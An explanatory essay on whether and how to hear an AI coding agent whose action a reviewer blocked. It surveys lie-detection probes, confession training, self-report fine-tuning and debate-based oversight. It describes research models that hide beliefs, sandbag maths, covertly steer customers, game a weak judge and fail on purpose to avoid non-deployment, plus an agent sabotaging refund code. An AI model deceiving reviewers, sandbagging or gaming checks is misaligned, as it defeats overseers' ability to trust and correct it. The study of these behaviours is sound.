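Online platforms remove posts and suspend accounts before hearing from the user, and they do so on a far larger scale. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge these decisions, first through the platform's own complaints system and then before an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

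Reversal rates vary widely between companies. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an unofficial tally of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome and a reversal rate of 39%. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its contested decisions, TikTok 46% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. The companies define a complaint differently, so these figures don't show which of them decides more accurately.

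It is tempting to read a 30% reversal rate as a 30% error rate, but people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 100. If half of the wronged authors appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 95 appeals and should reverse 50 of them, or 53%. Its error rate is 10%, and another 50 wrong removals remain that nobody has challenged. (These figures are illustrative.)

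The same difficulty came up in *Mathews*. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that people who appealed after the agency had reconsidered and refused them again won 58.6% of the time. The government preferred an overall reversal rate of 3.3%, which included people who never appealed and left out the mistakes that the agency corrected on reconsideration. With those corrections included, the overall rate was 12.2%. The US Supreme Court treated all the figures with caution, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence available at the time.

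Appeals, like flags, are therefore a weak way to estimate how often a company's reviewer is wrong. Programmers will complain about blocks that hold up their work, which will uncover some false alarms. To estimate the false alarm rate, the company needs to re-examine a random sample of all blocks, including those that nobody complained about.

Misses are harder to find through complaints, because the programmer whose change went through has no reason to object. The European system partly addresses this problem by letting people challenge posts that a platform has left up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about such posts, as well as about removed posts and suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*, a Turkish news report on the centre's latest figures, says that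 the centre overturned 74% of about 5,000 decisions to leave content up. It also found that 940 of 1,098 reported scams broke the platform's own rules. But someone had noticed each of those scams and reported it twice, whereas nobody may notice a gap in refund code until money goes missing.

A right to be heard also does little good if the person can't say anything. The European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Meta, which owns both, has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made these commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments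 under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Without an explanation from the user, a second review may only repeat the first, especially if the same system does both. An appeal against a blocked code change should likewise let the programmer point to something the reviewer didn't see.

Open appeals attract weak cases too. In Maynard's tally, platforms suspended users about 1.65 million times for repeatedly making plainly unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for more than 90% of these suspensions. Some of those users may have had a better case than the platforms thought, since the platforms judged the complaints and imposed the suspensions themselves. Still, given these numbers, the judges in *Mathews* seem to have had reason to expect that if objecting was easy, people would do it whether or not they had grounds.

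### Who is owed a hearing

The user whose work has stopped has the clearest claim to be heard about a blocked action. In the payment case, this is the programmer who asked for the repair and must now find another way to make it. The customers waiting for refunds also have an interest, though they may never learn that an AI agent was involved. A company can recognise both interests by telling the programmer why the reviewer blocked the change, offering a quick way to contest the decision, and having someone pay the waiting refunds by hand.

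People disagree about whether the agent itself is owed anything. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or agents in a morally important sense. They consider this uncertainty reason enough for companies to start preparing for systems with interests of their own.

Joanna Bryson took the opposing view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, directly or indirectly, so nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them morally or legally responsible for what they do. She worried that treating machines as persons would draw concern and resources away from people and let those who build and run the machines escape responsibility.

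The disagreement is partly about whether a goal that someone has designed or trained into a system can count as the system's own interest, and partly about what to do while nobody knows. It matters less for an ordinary block, because even if an agent had interests, it isn't obvious that rejecting forty lines of code would harm them when the same model can go straight on to another task. The argument for hearing the agent for its own sake would be stronger if the company planned to retrain the model or shut it down permanently because of what the reviewer suspected.

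A company that agrees with Bryson may still want to question the agent, as a court hears a witness who has nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, and the programmer may insist on it. Juan DeJesus, one of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he maintained that he didn't use drugs. He needed the money, and he knew whether he used drugs. In the payment case, the programmer needs the repair but didn't write it, and can't explain why three lines are missing without asking the agent.

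## What AI systems say when questioned about their conduct

If the reviewer asks the coding agent why three lines are missing, the agent's answer may be false. Researchers have looked for other evidence about whether to believe such an answer. They study the pattern of a model's answers across many questions, including how strongly it leans towards each answer. They also study its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

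A shop that rents a coding agent over the internet gets the agent's words and perhaps the probabilities the model assigned to them, but usually only the developer can read the agent's internal activity. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of access to four language models. Access to one layer of internal activity was crucial for catching lies, but deeper access was not. Outsiders sometimes can't question the model at all. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

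### Questions about something else

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that uses only the pattern of a model's answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how it works. After the model makes a statement, the researchers ask it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and record how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the model's answer to each. A simple classifier, trained on examples of lies and honest statements, uses those 50 numbers to predict whether the original statement was a lie.

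In the payment case, the reviewer might ask about the refund code and then ask an unrelated question, such as whether a tomato is a fruit (an invented example). A model that has just lied tends to answer unrelated questions a little differently from one that has told the truth. A detector based on these differences had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to reach a goal, where guessing would score 0.5. Unlike comparing newly sampled answers, this method tests the answer the agent has already given. But it doesn't show which part of the answer was false, and Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't find a good way to decide how high a score should count as a lie.

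### False statements that are not lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector that found no lie would be right, although the experimenters would record a failure.

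Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So earlier tests of lie detectors on such models are hard to interpret, whether the detectors did well or badly.

An experimenter has to infer what a model believes. They can ask a question when the model has no reason to lie, then ask again under pressure and see whether the answer changes. They can also check whether the model acts on the belief in unrelated tasks. With either method, showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test their detectors only on lies they can already expose in some other way.

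Even a perfect lie detector can only help the reviewer judge whether the coding agent believes what it says about the deletion. If the agent misread a file and says that another part of the software checks every refund, its statement is false but not a lie, so the detector would pass it. The detector would also pass the true but neutral claim that the old check was making the refunds fail. An engineer still has to find out whether the deletion is safe.

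### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 models that they instructed to lie. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly without encouragement to lie. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts told it to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

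The researchers then trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. Some of these models believed that the user was a woman. One used feminine endings for the speaker when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It said it had no information when asked whether it believed the user was male or female. In the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, it had stated that it knew the user was female and should deny it. Other models invented academic citations or deliberately did badly at maths.

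Besides the unrelated questions, the study tested two probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reads that activity while the model makes its statement. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read that activity as it answers yes or no. The fourth detector was a separate language model that judged the whole conversation, including the written reasoning.

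The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it passes. If 99% of statements were honest, a detector that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5 because it would catch no lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
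|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained models, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the way the researchers chose their cases helped it. To be sure a model held its hidden belief, they kept only conversations in which the belief appeared in the written reasoning, where the judge could read it. They also didn't tell the models to hide anything from the judge, and an agent that kept its aims out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

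The AUROC figures fell less than the balanced accuracy because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an answer a lie. The researchers set that threshold so that each detector would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On the trained models, the Apollo probe still scored lies higher than honest answers about three times in four, but few lies scored above the threshold. Thresholds are easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the share fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.

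The drop also has more than one cause. When the researchers instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, instead of training them to, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so both methods seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie, whether it is trained or instructed. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

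To see what these scores mean for a reviewer, take the 585 flagged actions from earlier, of which 90 are harmful. Suppose the agent denies wrongdoing every time, lying about the harmful actions and telling the truth about the harmless ones. Suppose also that the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest denials. The table gives the chance that an action is harmful when the detector has passed the denial. (These figures are illustrative.)

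| Balanced accuracy | Chance of harm after a passed denial |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15.4% |
| 0.65 | 8.9% |
| 0.82 | 3.8% |
| 0.85 | 3.1% |
| 0.91 | 1.8% |

The reviewer in the earlier example could allow an action only if the chance of harm was below about 2%. Of these scores, only 0.91 is good enough for that reviewer. It was the highest score on GLM 5.1, one of the models Cooney and colleagues tested, for any detector that reads a single layer and not the model's reasoning. It was measured on lies the model was instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools.

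### Asking whether the last answer was true

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether a direct follow-up question helps a probe detect lies. After a model answered, they asked whether it had responded truthfully, filled in "Yes" as its reply, and applied the probe to its internal activity at that point. The question made almost no difference when the probe's training examples resembled the test. When they didn't, it improved detection in Llama models, sometimes by a lot, but worsened it in Qwen models. A company would have to test the question on its own agent before relying on it.

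The probes also raised many false alarms when tested on a different set of conversations from the one they were trained on. For the Qwen models, probes set to catch 90% of the lies wrongly flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers. At that rate, anyone relying on the probe in the payment case would disbelieve nearly a third of the agent's honest explanations.

More recent work gives better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations whose content showed whether the last statement was false. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both its real goal and goals it didn't have, so the same words could be a lie or the truth.

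The probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. They scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that did badly at maths on purpose. The comparable figures in the earlier study were 0.62 to 0.75. The comparison is rough, since the new study used only some of the earlier models and added one of its own. It also kept only the lies that showed up in a model's written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about models that never write down their aims.

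A much simpler method did about as well as the probes. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. For example, a model might deny lying every time but give the admission a probability of 2% after a lie and 0.01% after a true statement. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. It needs only the probabilities the model gives to each answer, so a company that can't read its agent's internal activity might still be able to use it.

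The probe's success also depended on the setting of the question. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe, set to flag 2% of honest denials, caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the denials when free customers asked the same question. The researchers suggest that the model may in effect believe it has no hidden goal when it is talking to free customers. Similarly, the probe's AUROC on the maths model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

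A reviewer would probably learn more by questioning the coding agent in the session where it deleted the account check, with the forty lines in view, than by asking a fresh copy whether it ever sabotages code.

### Training a model to confess

A developer can try to train the agent to tell the truth about its conduct instead of trying to catch its lies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method in which a model produces its ordinary answer and a separate confession. The answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, while the confession earns one only for honesty.

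In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones. It reports whether the answer met each one and notes anything that was uncertain or needed a difficult judgement. A separate model scores the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheated on a task without being caught, it keeps that reward and earns another for admitting what it did. In the payment case, a good confession would list keeping refunds secure as a goal and state that deleting the account check might have violated that goal.

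OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and inventing facts. Averaged across the tests, the chance that the model misbehaved and then didn't confess was 4.4%. The share of misbehaviour that the model didn't confess is this figure divided by how often it misbehaved, so that share must be higher than 4.4% unless the model misbehaved every time.

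For example, out of 1,000 answers, 44 would contain misconduct that the model didn't confess. That would be 8.8% of its misconduct if it had misbehaved in 500 answers, but 44% if it had misbehaved in only 100. An agent that does harm 1% of the time could never score worse than 1% when unconfessed misconduct is measured as a share of all answers, even if it never confessed. These figures are illustrative. To judge whether an agent's silence is evidence that it behaved well, a reviewer needs to know what share of its misconduct it leaves out.

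Another of OpenAI's experiments tested whether a model would learn to cheat on the confession as well. The researchers scored both outputs with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted the labels. During training, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

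In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model already mostly reported this correctly. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had violated a specific goal, and less likely to report being unsure what had happened.

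Results on one test appeared to get worse. The researchers told the model that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. The same omission would be serious in the payment case, because the reviewer, who can already see that the agent deleted the check, wants to know why.

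Barak and colleagues compared confessions with a model's written reasoning as evidence. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, although in some cases the confession helped. The tests weren't well suited to confessions, since they mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done anything wrong. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning. But they follow a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer its questions honestly and leave out problems the form doesn't cover.

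### Practising on small mistakes

OpenAI rewarded confessions about many kinds of task. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a much smaller method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, making 770 examples. The model answered correctly in half of the examples and falsely in the other half, then truthfully told the user whether its answer was true. They trained GPT-4.1 on these examples, none of which mentioned secret goals.

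The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a secret goal and instructions never to reveal it. In one, it had to book travel for visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a secret goal. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of secret goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The ordinary model never admitted anything and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and it wrongly confessed in no more than 1% of the cases where it had no secret goal.

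Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret goal, depending on the task, compared with none from the ordinary model. On three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed just as much when the researchers had also given it an innocent cover story. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details worked best. Questions about whether the model had done harm worked less well, partly because some of the secret goals weren't obviously harmful.

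Training the model to admit mistakes mattered only if the mistakes were its own. When Li and colleagues trained it to admit false answers without also training it to give them, it revealed none of the details of its secret goals. They also tried questions so hard that the model consistently believed the wrong answer. Training it to say it believed that answer improved its honesty about secret goals much more than training it to correctly call the answer false, which did little. A habit of reporting its own beliefs seems to have carried over to the longer tasks.

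As a side effect, the training reduced how often the model followed a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61%. Since the instructions to keep the secret came from the developer's side, some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause.

The researchers wrote the secret goals into the model's instructions, and a model might be less able to report a goal it had picked up in training. The model also reported what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had done it, so an admission would give the reviewer a reason to look for sabotage but wouldn't prove that there was any. After the training, the model still pursued its secret goals and achieved them about as often as before.

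A company that doesn't want to alter its agent could train a copy to answer questions about what the original did. Li and colleagues found that the copy detected secret goals nearly as well but revealed fewer details, and that cover stories now reduced what it revealed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead describes an honest reporter contained in a small add-on to the model. Developers switch the add-on off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't change how the agent behaves.

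More generally, training agents to report their own misconduct has reduced undetected misconduct in tests.

### Whether honesty is the easiest course

Under Crawford and Sobel's theory, the reviewer has little reason to believe an agent that wants its work approved. Confession training is meant to change what the agent wants when it speaks, by making an accurate report the best way to earn a reward. Whether this works depends on the judge, which can be wrong about confessions as well as answers.

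Barak and colleagues argue that a model will usually confess honestly because doing so takes less effort than telling a convincing lie. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10% chance of writing code that works and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with code that doesn't, so cheating gets more reward on average. The model is then asked to confess. Lying might fool the judge half the time, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick it used, which should be easier the more blatant the cheating was. As long as the judge accepts that proof more than half the time, confessing gets more reward than lying.

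The argument is convincing for the chef's letter, because anyone can check a sentence's length once the model points it out. It is weaker when misconduct is subtle. Suppose the coding agent deleted the account check to open a gap and then reports that it removed a redundant check. To find out that this is false, the judge has to search the payment software for a second check, which a proper review of the code would already have required. If the judge missed the problem when it reviewed the code, it may well believe the false report too.

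In general, if the judge accepts an honest admission with probability a and a false denial with probability d, and the reward for acceptance is the same, honesty earns more only when a is greater than d. For the programming task, a might be 95% and d 50%. For the refund code, the judge might accept a bland denial 97% of the time but a complicated admission only 90% of the time, because it doesn't always understand the explanation. The agent would then earn more by denying everything. (These figures are illustrative, except the 50%, which is Barak and colleagues' example.) The agent could also appear candid by confessing to something minor, such as a badly named variable, while leaving out what mattered.

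A developer can discourage denial by giving the judge more time and computing power, or by rewarding more serious admissions more highly. The developer can also plant chances to cheat in training tasks, so that it knows in advance what an honest confession should contain. But this works only if the model also confesses honestly in other tasks, and a model that recognises the planted cases might learn to be honest only in those.

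OpenAI reports that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused about its instructions or unaware of its mistake, rather than trying to mislead. That is encouraging, but provoking a model to misbehave does not necessarily give it a strong reason to lie afterwards. Li and colleagues' tests did include orders to conceal, and the ordinary model obeyed every time. Their training overcame that, though an order in a prompt may be weaker than an aim the model acquired in training.

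A real hearing would also give an admission consequences that it doesn't have in training. In the payment case, the reviewer would block the code and the developer might retrain the agent. The agent may still confess if doing so has become a fixed habit. But if it has only learned that confessions earn rewards in training, and it has a goal to protect, it would have no reason to confess once it realised that training was over.

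### What an admission is worth

An admission can be useful evidence even if the agent rarely makes one. Suppose the agent admits wrongdoing after 20% of its harmful flagged actions and, by mistake, after 1% of its harmless ones. Among the 585 flagged actions, an admission would raise the chance of harm from 15.4% to 78%. A denial would lower it only to 12.8%. Even if the agent confessed to 80% of its harmful actions, the chance of harm after a denial would still be 3.5%. The agent would have to confess to about 89% of them before the reviewer could treat a denial as enough to allow an action. (These figures are illustrative.)

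The reviewer can therefore use the agent's statements as evidence against an action well before it can safely use them to clear one. It should still check any admission, because a model can be wrong about its own conduct, and a false confession would make the shop lose a sound repair. An admission is easy to check if it names the faulty line and the refund that would go to the wrong account, because an engineer can then try that refund on a copy of the payment system.

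## How explanations can mislead a reviewer

When an agent admits to something that an engineer can test, nobody has to judge how convincing the agent sounds. Many explanations are harder to test. If the coding agent says that the account check was old and made the refund code hard to maintain, the reviewer may have only a few minutes to decide whether that is a good enough reason. Researchers have studied how well people and AI systems make such decisions, mostly to learn whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI.

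### One adviser with a case to make

In a consultancy experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question after hearing from one adviser, usually an AI model. The experimenters normally tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is right half of the time. The judge can often question the adviser but can't fully check the replies. A hearing is similar because the agent has a reason to call its action harmless whether or not it was, and it usually knows more about the action than the reviewer does.

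Debate adds a second adviser, who defends the other answer and can point out the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early large comparison of debate and consultancy. It used no human judges. Instead, language models, mostly weaker than the one making the arguments, judged its answers on nine sets of questions that included reading, mathematics and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is easy to beat, though, because a judge who trusts a consultant that is wrong half the time will be right no more than half the time.

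The researchers therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it would have chosen. The adviser chose correctly 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In the earlier formula for the value of a hearing, this would make e and w equal, so listening would not help separate harmless actions from harmful ones. When a second model argued against the adviser's choice, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected slightly more of the right ones.

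### When people are the judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones. Each format had 448 sessions.

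Average accuracy barely changed when judges had one adviser, because two large effects cancelled out. When judges began with the wrong answer and heard a case for the right one, 74.7% ended up right. When they began with the right answer and heard a case for the wrong one, about half abandoned their correct answer.

In the published counts, the share of judges who agreed with the adviser rose from 62% to 84% when its position was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The adviser therefore gained about as much agreement when it was wrong as when it was right. Kenton and colleagues had found much the same with AI judges.

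Suppose a reviewer cleared 84% of harmless flagged actions and 63% of harmful ones. With the earlier costs of 2 for blocking good work and 100 for a miss, hearings that clear 84% of the harmless actions are worthwhile only if they clear fewer than about 9% of the harmful ones. (This comparison is illustrative, since a false claim about masks is not a harmful action.)

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people in total. Only one of the experiments was a consultancy. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, including the history of supersonic airliners, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. All the figures in this table describe human judges.

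| Study | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposing advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The fall from 51.25% to 48.75% fits 41 and then 39 right answers out of 80, a difference of two people, so it is no evidence that the adviser made people worse. The gain from debate in the same study is statistically significant, but those judges started ten points lower and had more room to improve. With so few people, the gap between the two final scores could be chance. The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence that debate is better for human judges, because its ten-point gap was significant overall. Most of that gap came from people with mainstream views, and debate's 4.7-point advantage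 among sceptics could be chance.

In both studies, hearing one side also made people more confident but not more accurate, so a reviewer shouldn't treat feeling certain after a hearing as evidence. Confidence was more informative after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in that analysis. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. If a reviewer were right 75% of the time about both harmful and harmless actions, a flagged action that the reviewer cleared would have about a 6% chance of being harmful, which is more than the 2% that the reviewer in the earlier example could accept.

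### AI judges can lose what they already know

A company with hundreds of flags will probably give many of them to an AI reviewer. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy, in which a judge hears from one adviser, on a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, without giving it any false beliefs first. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it heard the adviser, a statistically significant drop. It also fell after debates, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

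Other models responded to debate differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models got worse, although the drop was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72% to 48%.

The human judges in these experiments began close to guessing, so a misleading adviser could not lower their accuracy much. The commercial models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so an adviser who was wrong half the time had many chances to talk them out of right answers. An AI reviewer that has read the forty lines of code and has good reason to suspect them is in a position more like Claude Sonnet 4's. The explanation could make the reviewer's judgment worse than if it had relied on the code alone.

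AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and let the debaters see them. Every kind of AI judge they tested did better with debate than with consultancy. One possible reason for the difference is that their advisers could cite reference sources. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

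### Checking an answer after hearing it

An agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer even when the reviewer investigates it. People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias, and an explanation can give a reviewer such a belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each, on surgery, two areas of law, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants read GPT-4's answer to each question and its reasons, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

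The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But they were right about 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every answer without any research. The bias also appeared among participants who could earn $15 for each right answer.

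Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. That group is too small for a firm comparison. Two of its members scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than nearly all of them.

Half of the 106 people also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions didn't help, and in the study's first wave the people who received them did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Engineers therefore have reason to choose for themselves which parts of the refund code to test, even if the agent is sincerely trying to help.

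Recchia and colleagues also warn that the bias can begin before anyone speaks. Evaluators who can guess what a model would claim, and know that it is usually right, may lean towards that claim without hearing it. An engineer who has approved hundreds of the agent's changes might assume that there was a good reason for deleting the account check, and refusing to hear the agent would not remove that assumption.

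One sensible precaution is for the engineer to examine the deleted lines and write down a verdict before reading the explanation. The study doesn't show how well this would work, because its participants recorded a first opinion before they saw GPT-4's answer but did all their research afterwards.

### How persuasive the speaker could be

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Most participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI system that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had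 chosen the topics and prepared for them.

In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

Another result was that people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Reviewers who rely on whether an agent sounds dishonest would probably do badly.

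The experiments provide much less evidence about whether an engineer would approve harmful code. A policy opinion can't be checked against a right answer, and a £1 gift is a small decision. The participants had no record of actions to inspect and no duty to look for faults. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade, whereas a coding agent would normally be told only to fix the refunds. An agent with a harmful aim might still have its own reason to persuade.

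Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average persuasive effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect the shop, because approved code can go live within minutes.

When the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of human messages, the systems lost their lead over the debaters. Limiting how much an agent may write in its defence is therefore an easy precaution. But even the restricted systems were as persuasive as elite debaters who had received extra coaching.

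### From quiz questions to hearings

Accuracy figures from consultancy experiments don't carry over directly to hearings, because they depend on how often the adviser is wrong. A judge who always believes the adviser scores about 50% when the experimenters make the adviser wrong half the time. In the running example, only 90 of 585 flagged actions are harmful, so a reviewer who believed every claim of innocence would be right 84.6% of the time and would let through all 90 harmful ones. A company would find it more useful to see separate results for judges who heard a right adviser and judges who heard a wrong one.

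Experiments that assign the adviser a side may understate the danger. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when an adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it one. They think this is because advisers choose wrongly on harder questions, where the judge also struggles. An agent trying to do harm could likewise act where its reviewer was weakest. The advisers were also models trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

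However, reviewers can usually check the evidence themselves, which most of these judges could not. They can read the code, see which files the agent opened, and run the change on a copy of the system. For some questions in the 2024 study, the advisers had read an article that the judge could not see. Every judge did better by reading the article than by hearing advisers argue about it, in either format. For the shop, this favours spending an engineer's first half hour on the code rather than on the agent's account of it.

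The experiment closest to code review is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model wrote an answer and defended it, and a weaker model, which could see the work itself, decided whether the answer was right. Hearing a defence with no opposing argument made judges more willing to approve answers, whether or not they were correct. So access to the work doesn't by itself protect a reviewer from a one-sided explanation. However, all the judges were AI models, and the stronger models were trying to solve the problems and had not been told to sabotage them.

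### Adding an opposing speaker

Elasky and colleagues then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

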